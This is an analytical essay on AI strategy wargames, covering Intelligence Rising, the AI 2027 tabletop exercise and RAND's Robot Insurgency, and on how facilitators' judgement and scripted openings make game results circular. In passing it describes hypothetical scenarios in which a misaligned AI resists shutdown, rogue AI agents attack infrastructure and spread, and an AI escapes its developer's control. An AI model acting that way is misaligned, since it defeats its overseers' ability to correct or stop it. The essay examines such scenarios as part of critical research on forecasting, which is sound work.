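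The facilitators report that few games produced an agreement to slow down or jointly develop radically transformative AI, and that defections were common in those that did. An optional rule helps explain the defections. After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator secretly asks each one whether it will comply or try to defect, and indicates how easy defection would be given the effort the teams put into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources defects.

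Teams choose whether to comply here, but the summary may make defection sound more common than it was. If each of four signatories has a 30% chance of defecting, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one defects is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Under this rule, most games would end in a broken treaty even though each signatory had a 70% chance of complying. With only two signatories, the chance of a broken treaty falls to 51%.

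Requiring teams to write down "comply" or "defect" may also encourage defection, because it makes them think about cheating even if they would otherwise have spent the turn on something else. The rule isn't absurd, since real governments can also cheat at any time, but organisers could easily test its effect. They could ask the question in half the games with a treaty and, in the other half, see whether any team chooses to cheat as one of its ordinary actions.

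The final roll affects whether humanity survives. Each team that deploys radically transformative AI rolls separately to see whether its system is safe, and the ending is bad if any system is unsafe. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the ending is good 80% of the time with one deployment, 64% with two and 51% with three. This rule makes it dangerous for several teams to finish together.

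The calculation assumes that the rolls are independent. If every team had used the same safety method, their systems might all be safe or all be unsafe, and three deployments would end well about 80% of the time, the same as one. The dice rule therefore includes an assumption about how AI safety works that makes races look worse. The facilitator sometimes introduces a breakthrough as an independent discovery that anyone can use, which may also cause several teams to finish together.

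Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that, in virtually all the races they describe, humanity's survival was "left to the roll of dice", which they think everyone should find unacceptable. Even when all the teams keep an agreement to wait for safe AI, the facilitator typically still rolls a die. But the designers built this roll into the game, so it isn't evidence that the safety of real AI will depend on luck.

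The rules also include the facilitators' assumption that new factories in Arizona would be producing chips by 2026 or 2027. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took over its chip factories, and the facilitators found that disruptions like this slowed AI without stopping it. Players chose to invade, but the effect on AI progress depended largely on the assumption about Arizona. The researchers later pointed out that delays and lower capacity there could make a real disruption worse than the games suggested.

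### Patterns that players could have avoided

Some of the patterns depend much more on what players chose. The teams playing China and its technology company often sat together and planned their moves jointly, even though nobody had told them to and the facilitator had presented them as separate. The rules also allowed an American company to ally with China. This is some evidence that people who follow AI expect it to divide along national lines, though the choice of teams encouraged them to think so.

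Theft is another example. The facilitators list the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events in their games, although players didn't have to steal. In quite a few games, the runner-up launched an attack to stop the leader. But the game had a score for cyber power, allowed secret moves and let states win by building up power, so players had both the means and a reason to attack. Without the cyber power score, the same game might have produced fewer thefts.

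When a team was about to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator almost always offered it the option of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team ever waited. Teams sometimes paused development at an earlier stage, and the facilitators say that this often prevented a catastrophe.

The finding that everyone deployed counts for more because it goes against the players' known leanings. Many of them came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety, and some had spent the game talking about it. The facilitators also noticed that at least one team championed safety in almost every game, but they accept that this could simply reflect who was playing.

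The victory conditions could also explain the decision to deploy. A team on its last turn might win by deploying and had no later turns in which waiting could help. Suppose 95% of teams would deploy if real companies would deploy despite serious safety concerns, and perhaps 80% would still deploy if real companies would wait, because the teams want to win. A team's decision to deploy then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. In a game with no victory conditions and no known final turn, perhaps only 40% of teams would deploy if real companies would wait, and the ratio would be about 2.4. Deployment would then be better evidence about real companies because players would have less reason to deploy for the sake of the game.

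The rules also gave players who cared only about the result a reason to wait, because an unsafe deployment could make everybody lose. To find out why players chose as they did, the organisers could tell some groups that play will continue for several more turns and see whether anyone waits.

### A technology path that turned out to be accurate

The researchers made AI progress in Intelligence Rising faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to leave thinking that AI might progress faster than expected. The faster pace also kept the politics familiar, because less time passed before AI became powerful. At the time, the researchers did not intend to persuade players that the pace was accurate.

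By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had concluded, "to our chagrin", that the faster path was closer to the truth than they had expected. They describe the technology tree from 2020 as a surprisingly reasonable model of progress up to 2024. The credit for that belongs to the people who drew the tree. It would have been equally accurate if no one had played the game, because players could only move along the tree and could not change where it led.

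It is also a limited success for the designers as forecasters. They chose the pace for its effect on players, and it was faster than the one they believed in. They say they had anticipated an explosion in popular AI products but not ChatGPT specifically, and that the game gave start-ups no major role, although by 2024 start-ups were producing some of the best systems. They don't compare a list of dated predictions with what happened, so readers have to rely on the researchers' judgement of how accurate the tree was.

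The game would have given players the same impression of rapid progress even if AI research had stalled in 2021. Its fast pace later proved accurate, but players who left expecting faster progress were right only because the designers' assumption happened to be good.

### The loop between AI 2027 and its exercise

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI companies could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour tabletop exercise for 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff, and journalists.

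The exercise starts in the scenario's April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI system that programs better than people. China has stolen the weights and is running its own copy, and both sides are using AI to speed up their research.

The project says it begins there because April 2027 is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". It considers major government intervention unlikely before somebody automates research engineering, and it thinks no AI company is likely to become secure enough to keep China out in the near future. After that point, it expects governments to consider extreme moves, which makes the story much harder to predict.

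Most runs end with superintelligence. In some, the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company takes over, with an AI that may or may not follow human intentions. Cyberattacks happen in every run, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and in a few runs the conflict grows into a world war. The project says only that the exercise has helped its own thinking and that many participants have found it helpful too.

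The opening scenario explains much of what happens in the game. AI systems are already accelerating AI research when play begins, so it isn't surprising that most runs reach superintelligence. Playing a game adds no evidence that the events in its opening scenario will happen, so these runs are not evidence that a superhuman coder will exist by April 2027 or that China will steal its weights.

Theft occurs in both Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise, but these are not two independent signs that theft is likely. Players in Intelligence Rising often steal AI secrets, through their own moves and the facilitator's rulings. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the weights have already been stolen when play begins.

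*AI 2027* drew on earlier tabletop exercises, and the current exercise starts from *AI 2027*. The project says that "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of different people informed the scenario, while the introduction to *AI 2027* gives the number as about 25. The project also says it has developed and run over 30 iterations in all. These figures are compatible if about 25 exercises came before publication and the rest came later. About 25 also fits the reported number of players better than a dozen does, because with 8 to 14 people each, a dozen exercises would involve at most 168 people, while 25 would involve between 200 and 350.

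How circular this is depends on what the earlier exercises assumed, and the project's page describes only the current opening. The early exercises can't have started from the finished scenario, because the writers were still working on it. They may have used a draft with much the same opening. If so, the scenario's account of events after April 2027 would partly reflect runs that began with the writers' own assumptions. Or they may have started at an earlier point in the story and let the players decide whether to steal the weights. The theft would then have some support from people's choices, although somebody still had to rule on whether it succeeded.

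Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that governments would lose control of an AI race like this one, and *AI 2027* persuades her to raise it to about 27%, which multiplies her odds by 1.5. Then she hears that governments often lose control in the exercise too, multiplies her odds by 1.5 again and arrives at 36%. If the exercise only repeats the scenario's assumptions, she has counted the same evidence twice and should have stayed at 27%.

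The scenario's assumptions don't fix everything that happens in the game, since new players bring their own ideas and the endings vary. The players' choices after April 2027 can therefore add some evidence, particularly when players who disagree with the project's views still make the moves the scenario describes. Players who have read *AI 2027* are less useful because they already know one version of the story and may follow it or deliberately avoid it.

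*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project's written variant of *AI 2027*, changes some of the project's earlier assumptions. The leading American company has two rivals only a month behind it, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, also resists when the company tries to shut it down. Most of the story then unfolds very differently, although the dates stay the same.

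Nobody played this version as a game, and the same team's judgement determined how the story changed. But organisers could make a similar comparison with the exercise by starting some groups with a single leading company and others with three close rivals, keeping everything else the same. If governments lost control much more often in one set of groups, the organisers would learn how much their results depended on the number of leading companies.

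The AI Futures Project also explains that 2027 was its modal (single most likely) year for superhuman AI when it published *AI 2027*, not its median. The most likely year can still be improbable. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is her modal year, but she thinks there is an 85% chance that superhuman AI will arrive in another year or never. The team thinks much of the story would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035.

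By May 2027, people will be able to check the forecast behind the game's opening, in which an American company has a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. If neither has happened, the dated forecast will have failed, though the team could still argue that the exercise shows what would follow if both happened later. If both have happened, the forecast will deserve credit, but the endings players reached will still need separate support.

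### RAND's ready-made crisis

RAND uses its games for a more limited purpose. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. The scenario belongs to a series of exercises about crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Each run lasts two hours, needs at least ten players and is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Players act as senior members of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

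In the first turn, a massive cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories. The organisers wrote this development in advance, so it happens whatever the players recommended in the first turn.

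Fifty people took part across the four runs, 17 of them current or former government principals or staff and 33 of them analysts. Notetakers recorded the discussions, and RAND's analysts used the notes to list seven issues the players had struggled with, seven main capabilities they wanted and five plans or playbooks they thought the government should prepare. The capabilities and plans include the ability to shut down selected robots and infrastructure, secure communications, backup systems, a private channel to China and plans for communicating with the public.

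The biggest issue was who had carried out the attack. Players said an attack by China would be an act of war, and the United States would have to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players would want China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI agent, the United States would have to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so the players wanted to identify the attacker quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

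The scenario supplied part of this result too. The designers made the attacker's identity the main mystery of the first turn and asked players to decide, among other things, how to respond to that uncertainty, so players would naturally conclude that identifying the attacker was important. But the designers didn't need to tell them that the best responses to different attackers would conflict, and anyone can check that reasoning without trusting the game.

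Smith and colleagues chose a robot insurgency as their scenario because losing control of AI could do enormous damage, and they don't claim that the runs show such an insurgency to be likely. They describe AGI as hypothetical, say it is unclear how a loss of control over AI might happen, and call their list of capabilities incomplete. The exercise assumes the crisis, so its results address what the government would need if something like it happened.

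That question can have a useful answer even if the crisis never happens. Rehearsing a power cut can give a hospital good evidence about its preparations, such as whether anyone knows how to start the generator, without showing how often the power will fail. Similarly, some of RAND's players didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, or whether the government could carry out a large shutdown. Officials can investigate these gaps directly, much as Rubel's emergency agency could look up the rules for requesting federal help.

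The probability of the crisis still matters when somebody has to decide what to buy. A simple way to value a preparation is

value = P(crisis) × loss it would prevent − cost

Suppose a system for quickly identifying attackers costs $2 billion and would prevent $400 billion of damage in a crisis like this one. It is worth buying if the chance of such a crisis is above 0.5%. The exercise can help officials think about what the system would need to do and how much damage it might prevent. They have to estimate the chance of a crisis from other evidence, such as tests of what AI agents can do and the record of past cyberattacks.

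The value of some preparations depends much less on this probability. Being able to identify an attacker quickly would also help against an ordinary cyberattack by a foreign state, which is one reason to want it even if rogue AI agents seem far-fetched. A plan for fighting an AI agent that has already spread around the world has fewer other uses.

The details of the crisis also need to be credible, or the players may ask for the wrong things. Robot Insurgency has an AI agent that doesn't communicate and has no known motives, so players wanted experts who could analyse its psychology. If the agent had issued demands, they might have asked for negotiators instead. Specialists can judge before the exercise which version is more realistic, but repeating either one wouldn't show this.

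Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with some of the missing preparations in place. Players might, for example, start with the ability to identify the attacker quickly. If these groups make better decisions than groups without that ability, RAND will have some evidence that it would help in a crisis of this kind. For a fair comparison, the organisers would need to put similar players in both sets of groups and, before the first game, write down what counts as a better decision.

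## When the facilitator's own sense of what is plausible decides the outcome

The written rules of an AI strategy game leave the facilitator a lot to decide. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that most decisions in Intelligence Rising are open-ended policy actions, and that resolving them takes "significant on-the-spot judgement". A facilitator who finds a move plausible will tend to let it succeed, so organisers who cite that success as evidence of plausibility may only be repeating the facilitator's opinion.

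### From a player's claim to a roll of the dice

In free adjudication, the facilitator reads a move and then decides what could happen, how likely each result is, which one occurs, what else follows from it and what each team finds out. She may do all this silently in a minute or two. In a matrix game, the players argue about the move before she rules on it, so some of these decisions are discussed aloud.

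Professional Wargaming's *Kazhdyy Gorod*, an introductory matrix game about unrest in an invented city in a former Soviet republic, includes a worked example. The police chief claims that his officers will disperse protesters in an old industrial zone. He gives four reasons: his officers are experienced, they have light armoured vehicles, police in this country can use more force than Western police, and the zone has room for protesters to scatter. The facilitator accepts all four. Other players object that walls and fences would keep the vehicles away from the protesters, and that the protesters could fight back with pipes and lumps of concrete.

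The facilitator finds these objections weak. He thinks people angry about jobs and pay would stand outside a factory rather than occupy it. He also thinks this zone probably has no more makeshift weapons than anywhere else. He counts the two objections as one, which leaves the police chief with a bonus of three. The chief rolls two dice, adds three and succeeds if the total is seven or more.

He therefore needs at least four on the dice, which gives him a 92% chance of success. The chance would have been 83% if the facilitator had counted both objections in full, and 72% if he had also found one of them compelling enough to count double, as the rules allow. The players' arguments are the same in all three cases, and only the facilitator's view of factories and protesters differs.

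The facilitator's view of the world also matters before and after the argument. Players in *Kazhdyy Gorod* can rely on "reasonable assumptions", for example that trained soldiers fight better than untrained protesters, but they must establish anything less obvious through a successful move. The facilitator decides which assumptions are reasonable. Once a move succeeds, players can cite its result as an established fact in later turns. In an AI game, a generous ruling on a theft in the second turn could give State B an argument for why its other moves should succeed in the third and fourth.

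The dice rules contain assumptions too. If nobody argues for or against a move, it still has a 58% chance of success, and the guide acknowledges that this biases the story towards things happening. As an alternative, it suggests rolling three dice and requiring ten or more, and gives the chance of success as 50%. The chance is actually 62.5%, and requiring eleven or more would make it 50%. Other rules leave more to the facilitator's judgement. Under George Mason University's *Game Rules Kaliningrad 2018* (2018), the facilitator weighs the arguments and the difficulty of the action together and chooses a bonus or penalty for the roll.

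Secret moves get the least scrutiny, since only the facilitator hears the argument for them. *Kazhdyy Gorod* warns that their success depends on the facilitator's judgement rather than on agreement among the players, and suggests that organisers might allow each player only one per game. Organisers of AI games can't easily follow that advice, because stealing model weights, cheating on a treaty and hiding a training run all depend on secrecy. The other players therefore can't challenge some of the most important rulings at the time.

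### Why the results repeat the facilitator's belief

Suppose a facilitator always gives a certain kind of move a chance q of success. Let p be the rate at which such moves would succeed in the real world. If q has no connection with p, the move succeeds in the game with probability q whether p is 10% or 90%:

P(success in the game, if p is high) = q

P(success in the game, if p is low) = q

likelihood ratio = q ÷ q = 1

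Running more games doesn't help. If the facilitator rules on n such moves, the probability of exactly k successes is

C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The real success rate, p, appears nowhere in this formula, so no number of successes can favour one value of p over another.

For example, suppose a facilitator gives every attempt to steal model weights a 70% chance, and one team tries it in each of 43 games, the number that the Intelligence Rising paper covers. About 30 attempts should succeed. An analyst might then calculate a 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to find the range of underlying success rates that fit a count like this:

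[k/n + z²/2n ± z × √((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With k = 30, n = 43 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.81. This is an estimate of q, the facilitator's belief about how often such thefts succeed, so it would be the same even if real thefts succeeded one time in ten. The analyst could have learned the exact value of q, 0.7, by asking the facilitator.

The likelihood ratio is exactly 1 only if the facilitator's belief has no connection with the truth. If she knows about computer security, her choice of q is some evidence about whether such thefts are feasible. Suppose that 60% of people with her background would set q at 70% if the thefts are feasible, and 20% would if they aren't. Learning that she chose 70% then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Once the analyst knows her choice, the ratio stays at 3 however many games she runs at those odds, because the dice rolls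 add no further information about feasibility.

### Nationalisation in Intelligence Rising

One finding from Intelligence Rising may be partly circular in this way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that states found it hard to get companies to cooperate without intervening from above, and that full nationalisation was easier in China, while partnerships between government and companies were easier in the United States. They also report that facilitators differed in how they resolved attempts to nationalise a company.

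The number of rolls a facilitator requires can change how often an event happens in a game. Suppose one facilitator thinks an American nationalisation would have to get through Congress, survive in court and keep the company's best researchers from leaving. She gives each step a 70% chance and rolls for all three, but makes only one roll at 70% for China. American attempts then succeed about 34% of the time and Chinese attempts 70% of the time, so 20 attempts by each country would produce about 7 American successes and 14 Chinese ones. A second facilitator who made one roll at 70% for each country would give both the same chance of success.

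The first facilitator could well be right about the real world. An American company that sues its government has some hope of winning, much more than a Chinese company would. But the evidence for how hard nationalisation would be is in the law and past cases, which are presumably where the facilitator got her view. The extra rolls turn that view into a success rate but add no evidence for it.

Players may also have contributed to the real finding. The teams playing China and its technology company often planned together, so the company may seldom have resisted a takeover. If American company players usually fought nationalisation and Chinese company players usually accepted it, the difference would partly reflect what the players expected of those companies. To separate the players' influence from the facilitators', readers would need to know how many takeovers were attempted in each country,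 how the company responded and what odds the facilitator gave.

### When the facilitator needs a particular result

Circularity is a problem even when the facilitator honestly tries to judge what would happen. A further problem, according to Rubel, is that the facilitator may need a particular result for the game to serve its purpose.

In what he calls a rigidly assessed game, the rules determine what happens. If they represent reality well, an analyst can work back from the outcome to the reasons for it. In a freely assessed game, the sponsor's objectives, the time available and sometimes the interests of other stakeholders influence the umpires. The umpires may decide that a certain situation has to arise by a certain point. They then work out a plausible way to get there from the end of the last turn, given the players' new moves.

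Suppose the organisers of an AI game want players to face an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. By the third turn, the two AI companies in the game have spent heavily on safety and no crisis seems likely. The facilitator announces that a small laboratory has copied one of the models and removed its safeguards, and that the copy has escaped. The story is credible, and the players may learn a lot from dealing with it. But the escape would have happened whatever the players did and whatever is true of real AI systems, so it is not evidence that heavy spending on safety fails to prevent escapes.

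Rubel says that umpires do this most often in educational games, but sometimes in research games too. He says freely assessed games can still reveal relationships between events and defects in plans, but they can't show "who would win", and their outcomes carry less analytical weight than those of rigidly assessed games.

Rubel gives an example from the US Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, which he observed. American commanders on the brink of war had to make fast decisions to avoid catastrophic casualties. The control team had a small group of experts play the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, this group decided quickly and aggressively, which allowed the commanders to strike first and win overwhelmingly. People concluded afterwards that fast, networked command was a very good thing. Rubel thought the group had played the national leadership too unrealistically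 to support any such conclusion.

The same thing could easily happen in an AI game. If no player represents Congress, the courts, the public or a country's allies, the facilitator has to decide how they would react. A president might nationalise a company in an afternoon only because the facilitator left out the people who would have slowed him down, and the result may then look like evidence that governments can act quickly.

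The UK Ministry of Defence describes a milder kind of steering called moderation, in which adjudicators pull extreme results back towards the average. It warns that this can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck. Moderation is a particular problem in AI games, because organisers often run them to learn about extreme events. If a facilitator reduces a sudden jump in AI capability to a modest improvement because the jump seems far-fetched, the game will appear to confirm that progress is gradual.

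### Downes-Martin's case against adjudicators

Adjudicators have drawn forceful criticism from within their own profession. In his 2011 talk *Adjudication*, Stephen Downes-Martin, then a professor at the US Naval War College, called the adjudicator the *diabolus in machina*, or devil in the machine, of wargaming.

Downes-Martin accepts that traditional adjudication works for small battles. Adjudicators can use physics and the records of many past engagements to work out what could happen, then roll dice to choose among the possibilities. His example of a harder problem is an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, which he suggests no one has ever fought. Adjudicators also have no past transitions to advanced AI to draw on.

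Without such records, adjudicators have to decide what could happen as well as what does happen. They also decide what to tell each team and, if they are steering the game towards a useful problem, guess how the players will react. They do all this knowing little more than the players do. Downes-Martin concludes that adjudicators are the game's dominant players and "decide the rules of the game dynamically from a position of ignorance". In a later article, *Adjudication* (2013), he blames unreliable results mainly on two mistakes, treating adjudicators as impartial controllers and treating the players' decisions as the game's main output.

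Downes-Martin also cites psychological research showing that people in the bottom quarter of ability at a task tend to rate themselves well above average, and that older, experienced people tend to overestimate their control over events. He argues that adjudicators of novel problems are unskilled "by definition", because nobody has experience of those problems, and that they are unlikely to realise it.

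His criticism goes too far for AI games, which mix new problems with familiar ones. People know a good deal about how long chip factories take to build and how spies recruit engineers, so a facilitator can rule on these with skill. The same facilitator may still be guessing about how a company would lose control of a superhuman AI, because nobody has seen that happen. The criticism applies mainly to rulings on new problems like this one, which can easily determine how an AI game ends.

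Downes-Martin's solution is for analysts to study the adjudicators in the same way as the other players, and to concentrate on what everybody believed instead of what they decided. He thinks studying beliefs would be more useful because they tend to survive contrary evidence, so a belief that someone shows in a game will probably affect how they read real events. He presents this as a hypothesis.

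In a 2009 nuclear wargame at the Naval War College, analysts recorded what message each side meant to send with its actions and compared it with how the other side understood it. They didn't study the adjudicators this way, although Downes-Martin says they easily could have. In an AI game, analysts might ask the facilitator why she thought China would see a pause in training as a trick, and ask the people playing China whether they saw it that way.

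### What can be said for the facilitators

Facilitators can fairly say that they know more than a random member of the public. The three who ran Intelligence Rising have doctorates in history and philosophy of science, computer science and management information systems, and one of them wrote his dissertation on forecasting transformative AI. This background prepares them well to rule on AI research, but less obviously to decide whether a Chinese leader would respond to sabotage with a missile strike. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators can find it difficult to rule in real time on actions that span AI research, business strategy and great-power relations.

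Players can also supply knowledge that the facilitator lacks. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Suppose a facilitator is about to give a theft a 70% chance, but a player who has managed data centre security explains how the company would detect such a large transfer and cut it off. The facilitator lowers the chance to 30% because of what she has just learned. The evidence is the player's explanation, and an analyst should check it and take it into account even if the dice then allow the theft to succeed.

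A facilitator can also find a player persuasive for bad reasons. Professional Wargaming (2016) lists the need for facility with language as a weakness of matrix games, since it might put some players in a multinational group at a disadvantage. If a fluent player could raise the facilitator's estimate from 50% to 70% whether or not he was right, the increase is not evidence that he was right. Downes-Martin's view that beliefs survive contrary evidence suggests the opposite danger. If that view is right, many facilitators will hear a good objection and barely change their estimates.

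A ruling can also be useful even if it's wrong, because having to judge a specific move can expose a belief the facilitator had never stated. She might say in general terms that governments will control advanced AI, but then give every attempt at nationalisation poor odds. She and her colleagues can then ask why. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that they disagreed about nationalisation and about how to decide whether an advanced AI system was safe.

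The facilitators shared lessons from their games and made small changes to the rules as they went. This is sensible if the aim is to give every group a similar experience. For research, they would have done better to write down their disagreements before discussing them. If three informed people give the same nationalisation a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of success, readers should know that, but they cannot find out once the facilitators have agreed on a common approach.

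### What play adds to asking the experts

Some game adjudicators rely on expert advisers. Downes-Martin asks why, if these experts understand the problem better than the players do, the experts shouldn't replace the players. Someone who wants to know how likely a theft of model weights is could ask ten security specialists in an afternoon and get probabilities instead of a list of dice rolls.

Asking specialists directly is usually better than playing a game if the organisers can write the question down in advance. A game is more useful when the right question would never occur to them, a problem Schelling warned about. For example, a survey about theft might not include the case in which State B's government steals the weights without telling its own leading company, and the company then signs a safety agreement that the government is already breaking. If this happens in a game, the organisers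 can ask the specialists about it, and they should rely more on the specialists' answers than on the facilitator's ruling.

Brightman and Dewey say the value of wargaming lies in the dialogue within each team, not in its predictions or the outcomes of moves. Their view fits the circularity argument, because what players say to each other doesn't depend on a facilitator's odds. Rubel is warier of talk, and says that if the only data from an event is what people said, it wasn't truly a wargame. He and other wargamers disparagingly call such an event a BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table".

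These views are compatible if the game gives players something to talk about that an ordinary meeting wouldn't. For example, a president who nationalises a company and then loses its best researchers has to decide what to do next, and may have to explain the choice to an angry team-mate. The researchers left because the facilitator ruled that they did, so their leaving isn't evidence that real researchers would. But the discussion may reveal that the president has no plan for losing them, which could be useful to learn even if the facilitator set the odds of their leaving too high.

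Organisers could test how much play adds by giving one group of experts the opening scenario and three hours to list the ways it might develop, while a similar group plays the game for three hours. Independent specialists could then judge how many credible developments each group had found, without knowing which group was which. If the players did no better, the game would still be useful for training, but asking experts would be a cheaper way to explore the future.

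### Ways to limit the facilitator's influence

The simplest remedy is for the facilitator to write down her odds for the most likely moves before play begins. The working group that Downes-Martin chaired in 2017 similarly listed written, sponsor-approved adjudication rules among the features of good games. Downes-Martin and colleagues also recommended testing how much the results depend on doubtful assumptions.

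For example, an ending that requires three successful moves occurs 34% of the time if the facilitator gives each move a 70% chance, but less than 3% of the time if each gets a 30% chance. If reasonable people could choose either figure, readers can learn very little from the game reaching this ending.

Written odds also show when a facilitator changed her mind during play. If she wrote 70% for theft but used 30% on the day, she can explain why. Writing the odds down doesn't make them correct, however, and nobody can list every move in an open-ended game. Downes-Martin adds that people's statements about their own beliefs are unreliable, so analysts should compare what a facilitator wrote with how she ruled.

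Rubel suggests another way to make assumptions explicit. Designers could specify in advance how an enemy leadership thinks and how influence is distributed within it, have the umpires rule strictly on that basis, and then repeat the game with a different leadership. The facilitator of an AI game could do the same with nationalisation, assuming in some games that American courts allow it and in others that they block it. The results might show how the rest of the race depends on the courts' decision, though not what the courts would decide.

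A panel of experts, rather than one facilitator, could set the odds. Its members should write down their estimates separately before discussing them, or the most confident person may decide the result. Suppose each expert's estimate typically misses by 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of five estimates will typically miss by about 9 points. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a shared influence, such as having read the same scenario, the average will typically miss by more than 15 points. The benefit of a panel therefore depends heavily on its members' independence, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited facilitators through their own professional networks, which they acknowledge limits diversity.

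Training magazine's *Use Matrix Games in Training* mentions a simpler option, in which the facilitator asks the whole group how likely a move is to succeed. This brings in more knowledge, but players have an interest in the answer. For example, whoever plays the company that State B hopes to rob will want to call the theft unlikely. Downes-Martin and colleagues say that sponsors shouldn't adjudicate, and that one sign of a deceptive game is having advocates of an idea on the adjudication team. This warning can apply to AI games even when the organisers mean well. One purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so it would help to have people who doubt those risks make some of the rulings.

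Exchanging facilitators would show how much a result depends on who is running the game. Organisers could test this without replaying the game by sending a second facilitator the situation and the players' arguments, but not the original ruling, and asking how likely the action is to succeed. If one facilitator gives a nationalisation a 30% chance and the other gives it 75%, the write-up shouldn't treat its success as a finding. Close agreement would be more reassuring if the two had different backgrounds, since friends who helped design the same game might share the same mistake.

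Fixed rules would stop a facilitator from changing the odds to suit the story, but they have long been out of favour. Hanley (2017) recounts in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* that methods relying more on the game director's judgement became more popular as wargaming spread to other countries after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870.

Fixed rules don't remove the circularity, because q is then the belief of whoever wrote the table of odds. But other people can read the table before the game, criticise it and compare parts of it with historical records. They can't do this if the organisers put the rules inside a computer program that nobody can inspect, and Downes-Martin and colleagues list "black box simulations" among deceptive practices. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, wargamers at the Naval War College also deny that more technology necessarily makes a game more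 rigorous.

Rules also can't cover moves their writers didn't foresee, which are often the moves an exploratory game is meant to produce. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* concludes that human adjudicators will still be necessary, though they should have better tools. A reasonable compromise would be to use fixed rules for familiar matters, such as how quickly a company can build a data centre, and let the facilitator rule on the rest.

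Of the possible remedies, publishing every ruling would probably do the most good, because it would help readers judge all the others. The UK Ministry of Defence already asks that outcomes and the reasons for them be clear and open to scrutiny. A useful record would include the move, the arguments on both sides, the odds, the facilitator's reasons, the dice roll, and whether the facilitator needed a particular result to keep the game on course. The facilitator could release rulings on secret moves after the game.

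Recording every ruling, even in one line, would slow the facilitator down, and organisers might need a separate notetaker. Four teams taking two policy actions each per turn make 48 moves in a six-turn game, so 43 such games would produce about 2,000 rulings. Organisers could start with the few rulings in each game that most affected its ending.

An invented example from Rubel shows why readers need this record. Two wargames each end with several ships of the same type sunk. In one game, the umpires had carefully assessed the ships' defences. In the other, they had sunk the ships on purpose to see how the commanders would handle the reports. Without the record, a reader could take both results as evidence that the ships are vulnerable.

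## Whether players choose as real decision-makers would

Players' choices are the part of a game that its designers don't write, so they are the most likely source of new evidence about the future. But they are good evidence only to the extent that a real president or chief executive in the same position would choose similarly. Even a complete record of the facilitator's rulings can't show whether the players behaved like the people they represented.

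A role-play at a New Zealand company apparently predicted how real decision-makers would choose, but the company ignored it. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) recounts that Contact Energy wanted to know how electricity generators would behave after the government split up its own generating business. The company's executives played the generators' managers in a series of trading simulations. They behaved so differently from how they expected people in the market to behave that they dismissed the results. A manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future" and that dismissing it had come at some cost to the company.

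One manager's recollection is weak evidence. But Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, also ran experiments that are the strongest evidence for using role-play to predict decisions.

### Acting out real conflicts

Green built on earlier work by J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School. Their method, which they later called simulated interaction, uses real conflicts, usually with the names changed. Each player receives one role and reads a description of the conflict. A group with one player per role then acts it out until they reach a decision or run out of time. The players then choose from a short list the option that matches their decision, or the decision they think they would have reached with more time.

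In the Nurses Dispute, for example, hospital nurses had gone on strike because management had offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Two players represented management, two represented the union and one was a mediator. If the two sides hadn't agreed within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, just as a new employment law required mediation in the real dispute.

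For comparison, other students read about the conflicts and picked the decision they thought the real parties had made, using only their own judgement. Green also emailed 558 addresses, mostly of game theorists, and 21 experts made predictions. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts to five from the earlier research. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight.

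| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers disagree about buying new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
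| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

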